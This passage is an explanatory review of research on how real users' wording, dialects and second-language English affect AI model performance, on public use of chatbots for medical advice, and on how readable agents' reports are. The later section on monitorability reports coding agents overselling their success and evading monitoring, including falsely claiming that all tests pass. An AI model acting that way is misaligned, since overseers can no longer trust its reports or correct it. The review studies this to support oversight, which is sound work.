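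Recent conversations also produced more accurate forecasts than old ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Some forecasts based on recent conversations were still far off. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It did this about 21 times as often as predicted, mainly because the test setup differed from the live system.

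Replaying conversations cannot fully replace invented scenarios. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, and past conversations contain few examples of what people will ask of a model with new abilities. The experiments with simulated tools suggest that developers should build scenarios for such cases around real code and records.

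## The same request in other wording, dialects and second-language English

Simulated and real users differ in what they reveal and when, as well as in how they write. To isolate the effect of the writing, researchers can reword a task with a known answer and check whether a model still gets it right. The same method works for dialects and second-language English.

### One benchmark in 1,200 styles

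In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) started with 100 short character descriptions, such as a restaurateur who objects to graffiti. They made 12 versions of each by adding an age group, an education level, a native language, or a gender or sexual identity. They then had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, rewrite benchmark tasks as each character might phrase them, and told it to keep the key information and add nothing. The tasks were questions about a passage, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and programming problems. Ten open-weight models attempted the tasks.

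On the passages, scores were 20% higher for the best quarter of the characters than for the worst quarter. The difference was 11% on everyday situations and 28% on programming. The paper calls these percentage points, but they are relative differences. Qwen3-32B, for example, got 78% of the everyday questions right in the best styles and 73% in the worst. On programming, it got 18% and 12%.

Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 1,200 styles would show a gap even if the scores differed only by luck. A better sign of a real effect is that different models do badly with the same characters. The correlation between models was 0.84 on the passages and 0.44 on programming, but only 0.07 on everyday situations, where the gap may be mostly chance. Fourteen characters ranked in the bottom quarter for most models on all three benchmarks. Nine of those fourteen had not finished high school,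 compared with one in twelve of all the characters.

These are some features of the rewritten passages:

| | Best characters | Worst characters | Standard English rewrite | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grade needed to read it | 11.5 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Syllables per word | 1.65 | 1.44 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| Nouns (% of words) | 29 | 25 | 29 | 25 |

The styles that score best closely match the standard English Gemma wrote when asked for it, which fits the worry about machine wording. But the original passages are nearly as plain as the rewrites that score worst, so the low scores may come from details Gemma drops when it imitates plain speech. In one story, it changed "iPad" to "tablet" and "Shanghai" to "China", and left out a character's name. A model that answers "a tablet" is right about the passage it read but can still lose marks, because the scoring compares its answer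 with the one for the original passage.

Truong and colleagues used a model to check that the passages still contained the answers, but kept those that had lost up to a quarter of them. They report that a stricter rule made no meaningful difference. Even so, some of the measured effect could come from the missing answers.

### Getting every version right

Another way to test wording is to give a model several versions of each task and count only the tasks on which it gets every version right. This is much harder than doing well on average. Suppose a model succeeds 96% of the time and each task comes in ten versions. If success on one version says nothing about success on the others, the chance of passing all ten is

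$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66.$$

If the same 4% of tasks defeat the model however they are worded, it passes all ten on 96% of tasks. Its average is 96% in both cases. More generally, if a model's average success rate is $p$, the share of tasks on which it passes all $k$ versions must satisfy

$$1-k(1-p)\;\le\; P(\text{all } k)\;\le\; p.$$

The lower limit applies when no two failures fall on the same task, which in this example gives 60%.

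Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, ran such a test on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. A model wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three only rephrased it, three added a further requirement that didn't conflict with the first, and three changed the requirement slightly (from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", for instance) or moved it to a new task. These are the percentages of prompts on which three of the 46 models passed every version:

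| Model | Original only | Original and 3 rephrasings | Original and 3 with an added requirement | Original and 3 with a changed requirement or task | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |

Rephrasing lowered scores the least. GPT-5 scored 78.4%, well above the 66% expected if its failures were independent, so its failures cluster on certain tasks. This kind of score can fall but not rise as versions are added, so the drop doesn't show that the model did better with the original wording. The score would also drop for a model that succeeded equally often with every wording but failed on different tasks with each. Such a model would be unreliable, but it wouldn't put any group of writers at a disadvantage.

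Dong and colleagues also tested whether two small Qwen models were better at following prompts that were more familiar to them, as measured by perplexity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, perplexity scored 0.50 and 0.53 at predicting which prompts the models would follow. The 2022 study, in contrast, found that low-perplexity prompts work better, but it compared different wordings of the same task. Dong and colleagues pooled different tasks, and differences in difficulty between them could hide a modest effect.

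The strongest current models are also inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each (16 correct answers) averaged 86%.

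GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and got 16 out of 16 on 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been only 70%, but it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

Most of these errors have little to do with wording. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the variants could change a picture's layout or the correct answer as well as the phrasing. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from models giving different answers when asked the identical question again. However, in 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which suggests a bias towards familiar text.

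Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, so the 86% doesn't describe everyday use. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants.

### Requests to an email assistant

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a request's style affects the work agents complete. They used 400 questions about archived emails, 50 conversations in which an assistant uses tools, and 90 office email tasks. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the requests in various styles, and another model rejected any version that changed what was requested. The table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's scores on the unchanged requests, then the change in percentage points for each style.

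| Style | Email questions | Tool conversations | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged requests | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Padded with chatter | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |

Casual wording made no significant difference on any of the three tests, which fits the RealSWE result for coding agents. Formal wording did far more harm, although a model had written it. With formal wording, the agent took no action in 12.2% of the office tasks, up from 0.4%.

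Chen and colleagues think the cause is how directly a request states what the person wants. The formal versions often put the main verb in a subordinate clause, which makes the request less direct, as in "I would be grateful if the message could be forwarded" (an invented example). If they are right, a blunt "forward this to sam" should work very well, and people who were taught that direct requests are rude may get worse results.

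The researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two of the weaker results are probably due to chance. Results from the 50 tool conversations are especially noisy. Making those requests more concise lowered the score by 9.0 points, but it appeared to help in the office tasks. The losses from indirect wording are more convincing because they occurred on all three tests.

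### Second-language English

In the best-known early study, *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. Each person saw a task and the desired output, and wrote the missing part of the prompt. On questions with a definite answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. The gap was about two percentage points between native speakers from Western countries and everyone else.

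On other tasks, the order reversed. GPT-4o inferred the correct rating from 77% of native speakers' food reviews and 84% of non-native speakers' reviews, partly because it overestimated how positive the native speakers were. Most participants rated their own English as advanced, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

Telling the model whether the writer was a native speaker had a much larger effect. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 88% when correctly told that the writer was a native speaker and 63% when correctly told that the writer was not. It also scored 63% when the researchers falsely labelled native speakers as non-native. The label evidently caused the drop, since Sonnet answered some questions in languages such as Spanish or Indonesian.

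Later studies generate the English automatically, which allows much larger tests. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) converted six benchmarks into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English, and tested seven models. The largest drop was 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for learner English, but some of the converted text would puzzle a human reader too. One arithmetic problem that began "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", even though a model had checked that the meaning survived.

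The most recent study, *Lost in Translation* (2026), uses more realistic tasks. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens took writing requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of skill. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling, each on a four-point scale. Then 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000 versions.

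The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but a request with weak organisation or vocabulary tended to produce an answer with the same weakness. Each one-point improvement in one aspect of the request raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from worst to best in one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points if the effect is the same at each step. A gain of 0.42 points is large enough to notice when someone asks for help with an important letter. However, one of the aspects, "content", includes how fully the writer develops an idea, so a low content score may mean that the request contains less information.

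### Dialects

Dialects have rules of their own, so a dialect speaker's request isn't a standard one with mistakes in it. Chen and colleagues converted their email requests into four varieties of English with a program that applies documented grammatical features. These are the changes in GPT-5.6 Terra's scores, in percentage points:

| Variety | Email questions | Tool conversations | Office tasks |
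|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

The model failed only 7.2% of the unchanged email questions, so even small losses matter. A further 3.9 points means it would fail someone writing this form of Indian English about 50% more often. This is a deliberate worst case, because the program used every dialect feature it could. Real speakers mix dialect and standard features, and many write to a computer differently from how they talk.

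Other tests find losses too, though their size depends heavily on the task. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and asked them again in Chicano, Appalachian and Southern English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 17 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and by less than 2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. This method overstates the loss because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, which any rewording can turn into wrong ones, and it leaves out questions the models first got wrong but might have answered correctly when reworded.

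### Machine-written training or the standard English of the web

Machine-written training text can't fully explain the dialect gap, because the gap is older. Researchers reported dialect disparities in hate-speech detection in 2019 and racial disparities in speech recognition in 2020, before developers widely trained chat models on machine-written instructions. The web, news archives and published books contain far more standard English than Nigerian or Appalachian English, and *DiaLLM* (2026) attributes models' difficulties with dialects to this imbalance.

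*DiaLLM* describes further pretraining of three small models on a collection covering 18 varieties of English. Their benchmark results depended mainly on this stage and the fine-tuning after it, while the final alignment stage, which adjusts how a model responds, barely changed them. This suggests that the training text matters more than the final alignment, but it doesn't distinguish the effects of human text from those of machine text.

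Training on machine-written text could still worsen models' existing problems with dialect. A model that rephrases web pages for training will probably turn dialect into standard English unless told otherwise, and one that invents user requests will seldom write them in Singapore English. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) summarises research in which training only on synthetic text at best passed on existing biases and at worst erased linguistic diversity.

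Researchers could separate the two causes by running a four-cell test with standard and dialect requests and also measuring the dialect gap before instruction tuning. If the gap is 5 points after pretraining on human text, stays at 5 with human-written instructions and grows to 8 with machine-written ones, the machine-written instructions added 3 points. Comparing a model pretrained on original web pages with one pretrained on rephrased pages would show whether rephrasing widens the gap.

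No published study seems to have done this for dialects. The closest evidence is the earlier result that tuning on clean instructions made one model worse at handling damaged ones. People had written some of those clean instructions, so tidiness may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Whether newer models have smaller gaps

Newer models are more consistent. Moving from the original IFEval prompts to all ten versions lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 55% and GPT-5's by 18%. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right on 50% of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so on 74%.

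Progress on dialects and second-language English is less certain. Lee and colleagues found that models specialised in reasoning handled other varieties of English better. In the email tests, though, GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on standard requests but had significant losses in six of eight dialect comparisons, while the weaker Kimi K2.6 had no significant losses. Reusens and colleagues likewise found that the larger models of 2024 were more sensitive to whether a native speaker had written the prompt. In speech recognition, a comparison of 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 found that the gap for minority accents was not reliably shrinking, according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026).

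None of these studies tests successive generations of one chat model family, up to the current one, on the same dialect prompts. Such a test would need tasks that current models still often fail, because on an easy benchmark every group's score approaches 100% and the gap shrinks even if the models understand dialects no better. It would also need requests written by speakers of each variety, because a program that applies every documented feature of a variety at once may produce English that nobody writes.

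## Members of the public asking for medical advice

Tests that change a request's wording or dialect keep its facts the same, but people who need medical advice often don't know which facts matter. Someone with a terrible headache might describe the pain and leave out a stiff neck, which can be a sign of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. Such an omission can be dangerous because many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. In a survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who used AI for health information gave this as a major reason for doing so.

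### A randomised study with 1,298 people

The best evidence on how people fare when they ask LLMs for medical advice comes from an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants each read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant.

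The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or no chatbot. People without a chatbot were the control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in at most about 48% of cases.

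The scoring may exaggerate the drop from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. That can't explain the lower scores for the course of action, though, since everyone had to choose exactly one.

### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation. The figures are percentages.

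| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

The average falls from about 95% to 69% when a person has to describe the problem. It then falls by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer, so the larger drop comes after the model has given its advice.

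To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so people did barely better than if they had picked at random.

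In one case, two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. It told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The wording may explain the different advice, but a chatbot can also give different answers to identical messages, so the researchers would have to send each message many times to show that the wording was responsible.

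When a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer included one about half the time. If the models had asked enough questions to obtain every fact, and had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, a rough estimate of the final score at the same rate is 48%, about level with the control group. The real gain might be larger, because a better-informed model might also offer fewer wrong suggestions. But asking more questions would probably not be enough unless the models also gave clearer answers.

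### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, ten times for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

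A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's success from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference among people. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. All-or-nothing results in the simulation lower these slopes somewhat, because people's success rates vary less. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help predict which scenarios people would find hard. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but none of their margins of error comes near 1.

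The wording of the messages is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to use lay terms and keep its messages short. They had also told it that it had no medical knowledge, but an instruction doesn't remove what a model has learned. GPT-4o could still recognise the best suggestion in a list, the step where people lost the most accuracy.

In Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right much more often than the physicians. This is impressive evidence of diagnostic skill, but it doesn't settle how well the system would work for real patients, who may forget symptoms or misunderstand questions, and who have to decide whether to believe the diagnosis and go to hospital.

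### Changing only the wording

The Oxford results reflect both missing information and the way people use answers. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude both factors by testing without patients and changing the style of written messages but not the clinical facts.

The study used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a medical summary written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. It altered these messages in nine ways. Some alterations were mechanical, such as typing errors or extra spaces. For others, Llama-3-8B rewrote the message to sound less certain or more dramatic, or changed or removed the patient's gender. The models giving advice were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

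Another model then sorted each reply by whether it advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or a test or other resource. Because advice can change even when the message doesn't, the researchers subtracted the rate of change between repeated answers to the original. These are the remaining effects on advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Any change in advice | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
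|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Lower-case text moved advice mostly towards staying at home. With typing errors, most of the extra changes seem to have been away from staying at home, and the 1.0 in the middle column could be due to chance. Advice on whether to see a clinician was steadier, with 2.8 points of extra change on average. Overall accuracy did not change, so new correct answers must have offset the new errors, but that does not help someone wrongly told to stay at home.

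Under most of the alterations, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. Extra spaces alone led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men under several alterations, but the models still wrongly told women to stay at home more often. The researchers chose some alterations to represent groups such as people with limited English or health anxiety, but did not collect messages from those groups.

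Gourabathina and colleagues also altered 1,333 case descriptions and tested diagnosis in simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and 7.5 points when the model only read the case, so their figures don't support their conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

Some of the alterations may also change the information in a message. "I think I might have had a fever" is weaker evidence of a fever than "I had a fever", so a doctor could reasonably respond differently. A follow-up by the same group, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), therefore compared models with 36 medical students and found that the models were more sensitive to style than the students were. Its main measure was mutual information, or how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one.

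This measure is a poor choice for the comparison because it is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it half the time and changes one answer in ten scores 0.53 bits. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores don't show that they were less stable than the students.

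### Newer models and the form of the answer

All these models are old by 2026 standards. One of the Oxford researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a prominent study of a newer system, reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. However, that test used written cases and made the tool choose one of four lettered options without letting it ask questions.

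Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran its 60 basic cases on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. These are the percentages of answers within the range that the original study counted as correct:

| | Answer given as a letter | Answer given in prose |
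|---|---|---|
| **Original structured wording** | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| **Patient-style wording** | 84.4 | 78.7 |

With patient-style wording, the models scored 2.6 points higher when they answered with letters and 1.9 points lower when they answered in prose, so the wording did not consistently reduce scores. The comparison with letters is imperfect because the structured version also asked for an explanation and a confidence score. Missing information mattered more. With patient-style wording and prose answers, the models scored 84.7% on cases that included measurements or test results and 72.6% on those with symptoms alone. The true effect of missing information may be smaller, because the original study kept the same correct answer after removing the results, when a doctor who knew less might reasonably have chosen differently.

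A model wrote the 60 patient-style versions. A doctor checked them and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, so the researchers replaced those eight. Studies that rely on a much weaker model, such as Llama-3-8B, to change only the style may contain similar errors.

The form of the answer had its largest effect on the four clearest emergencies. With patient-style messages, the models recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in 21% of letter answers and 50% of prose answers, though all the prose answers recommended prompt care. For a suspected diabetic emergency, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Across all 60 cases, 60% of prose answers made the urgency depend on something the patient should check or report, and 37% asked a direct question,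 but the test ended before anyone could reply.

So newer models seem to handle patients' wording reasonably well, but these tests had no participants, so they can't show whether people have become better at using the advice. A trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared DeepSeek with a search engine among 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Its results could help answer that question, but they don't appear to be public.

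### Systems that ask before they answer

Doctors ask questions because patients may not know what is relevant. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do the same. Of its first replies, 88% included a specific clarifying question, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. In a study, 130 people tried both versions on their own health questions. They rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

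Earlier interviews had shown that people can miss a model's questions. One model put its questions inside long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Another participant took them for "rhetorical questions". The final design put the questions in a separate column, so its better ratings reflect the layout as well as the questions. The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than the accuracy of the advice.

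Evidence on accuracy still comes largely from simulations. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that follows doctors' flowcharts and took the correct path in 99.1% of cases in simulated conversations. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 ran the triage tool, simulated the patient and served as a judge alongside human evaluators. Given the Oxford results, a high score with a simulated patient is weak evidence that the public would do well.

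Some newer studies do involve the public. Google's history-taking chatbot interviewed 98 patients at one hospital, and the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians did correct or add to as many as six conversations, and the study had no comparison group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared structured agents with a minimally prompted chatbot in a study offered to 5,960 US adults. Clinicians judged the structured agents more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the agents' users more often felt prepared, though preparing for a visit is easier than deciding whether to make one.

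A trial that began recruiting in July 2026, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, comes closer to the Oxford question. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences plan to give 220 people either standard GPT-4o or a version that asks about symptoms first and then lists possible conditions, their likelihood and a recommended course of action. The modified version addresses the missing information and the difficulty of choosing among suggestions. If it works, finding out which change helped would take two more groups, one with only the questions and one with only the clearer answers.

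## Reading and correcting agents that work in machine-written text

A chatbot user can read a reply before acting on it, but an agent that edits files or deletes email reports its actions only afterwards, sometimes after an hour of work. To stay in control, the person in charge has to understand these reports, and the agent has to respond to objections. Machine-written text could lead models to write in a style that people find hard to follow, or to give too little weight to a short, hurried human message in a session that is mostly machine-written.

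### Features that slow readers down

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They studied 14 models, of which nine were large recent ones, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and five were small open ones. Twelve of the models chatted with a simulated user on ten topics, the nine large ones hunted for bugs in five software projects, and all 14 wrote essays on assignments for American school students. These are some of the features, with examples from the models' text:

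| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| A clause that leaves out "that" | "leave the job you hate" |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| A lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Related words that are far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." |
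| Unusual combinations of words | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" |

In the guitar sentence, eight words separate "guitar" from its verb, "teaches". The last example apparently means that each new test failed on the old code, as it should, but a reader has to know that programmers call a failing test red.

All nine large models used unusual word combinations, and paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things, more often than students did in 2,934 high-scoring essays. In chat, most of the models also used longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" than film and television subtitles. Both comparisons somewhat favor people, because screenwriters write dialogue to be understood at first hearing and teenage students tend to write more simply than adults. For chat and coding, there are no human figures for nouns used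 as verbs or for lifeless subjects.

The researchers therefore added a comparison that doesn't require similar human text. They used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same content but tends to replace odd phrasing with ordinary phrasing. In an invented example, "calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same thing without it.

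Translation made nearly all the features rarer in the large models' chat and coding text. The changes were smaller in their essays, which they wrote in reply to a single prompt. Translation flattens human style too, so a lively newspaper column might change just as much. But it hardly changed the text of the small Llama models, so it didn't flatten everything. In the Olmo family of small open models, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version, and largest in the version trained to reason. This suggests that the later stages of training are a cause, but those stages usually combine machine-written examples with reinforcement learning, and the pattern doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

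Clark and colleagues counted features of the text but did not time readers or test their comprehension. Some of those features are harmless in context, such as the omitted "that" in "activities they care about" and the use of "mirrors" as a verb. A denser reply can also be shorter, which might save the reader time overall. In the coding sessions, they analysed only the last message the model wrote before handing control back to the user. Someone investigating what an agent did would also have to read the messages between its actions, and perhaps its reasoning, and these could be easier or harder to follow than the last message.

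### Training a model to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspect that models that learned from human writing drift away from it because of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow it. If limited space also favors short text, models may learn to pack more into fewer tokens.

They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one sentence. Many of the events had two correct versions that differed by a single token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was

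$$R = c\,f - \lambda n,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence is correct and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if its format is right and 0 otherwise, $n$ is its number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Some runs also had a brake, of strength $\beta$, that penalised the model for moving away from its original habits. In theory, the best strategy with the brake on is

$$\frac{p(\text{short})}{p(\text{long})} = \frac{p_0(\text{short})}{p_0(\text{long})}\,e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta},$$

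where $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens saved. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04. If the original model used each version half the time, a penalty of 0.03 would raise the short version's share to 68%, and a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. Without the brake nothing limits the shift except the length of training, so even a tiny saving can eventually settle the choice.

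The results fit this well. Without the brake, every penalty tested made the model omit an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. With neither the brake nor a penalty, the preference varied from 0% to 100% between runs, so the penalty determined its direction. With the brake, the shift was more gradual. People, by contrast, choose according to context and are more likely to include "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

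The habit spread only slightly beyond the phrases the model had practised. The model also began to drop "that" in new phrases, such as "sure that the door was locked". Of four less closely related choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the brake. The model's use of the passive and of "in order to" did not change.

This shows that a small reward for brevity can change a model's grammar without anyone asking it to write densely. It is much weaker evidence about the large models, because Clark and colleagues could not observe how developers trained them, and because leaving out "that" is a much smaller change than writing "calendar it". Some training also encourages longer answers, since human raters tend to prefer them.

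More capable models don't have to write in this style. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, though the difference was clear in only eight of them. Readers may also adapt. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026) points out in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* that exposure could help with phrases that are merely unfamiliar, but it won't remove the limits of working memory.

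### Readable reports that mislead

Difficult prose is only one threat to monitorability. Monitorability is how well people or their tools can tell from a model's text what it is doing and why. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report based on 25 interviews with experts. It describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and considers how each could get worse. All three rely partly on text, and plain wording helps little if the text is false or leaves out something important.

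Agents already oversell their success and evade monitoring in ordinary coding sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite Transluce's analysis of their public collection, which found overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. A report that "all tests pass" is easy to read, but if the tests failed, it does more damage than a report made hard to read by stacked nouns.

Developers can also have a second model read an agent's text and flag possible problems, and that model may have no trouble with dense writing. A hard style mainly affects the people who have to judge those flags, or who read the agent's reports without a second model's help. To measure this effect, researchers could give programmers an agent's reports in the original and in a plainer version with the same facts, plant an error in some of them, and compare how often and how quickly the programmers find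 it.

### Short corrections in long sessions

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code's users push back after almost half of their prompts and interrupt it before it has finished in 4.5% of turns. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) lists similar reasons for stepping in when agents use websites: mistakes, repetitive loops, preferences the person had not stated, and the wish to prevent an irreversible error.

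The corrections are usually brief. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes instructions for a simulated user meant to behave like people in real sessions. The simulated user should accept the result about 55% of the time, correct a detail about 30%, and report a failure about 7%. The sample corrections are "no, keep the old signature" (a signature is the line that defines a function's name and inputs), "don't touch the tests" and "put it in utils".

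Such a message is a tiny part of the text the agent reads. In one set of agent histories assembled for testing, the average length is about 100,000 tokens, and only nine of roughly 120 turns come from a user. "Don't touch the tests" takes up about five tokens, or one in 20,000. Nearly everything else is the model's own messages and the output of its tools. If models respond best to machine-style text, a casual human sentence might easily have less influence here than the text around it.

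### The OpenClaw email incident

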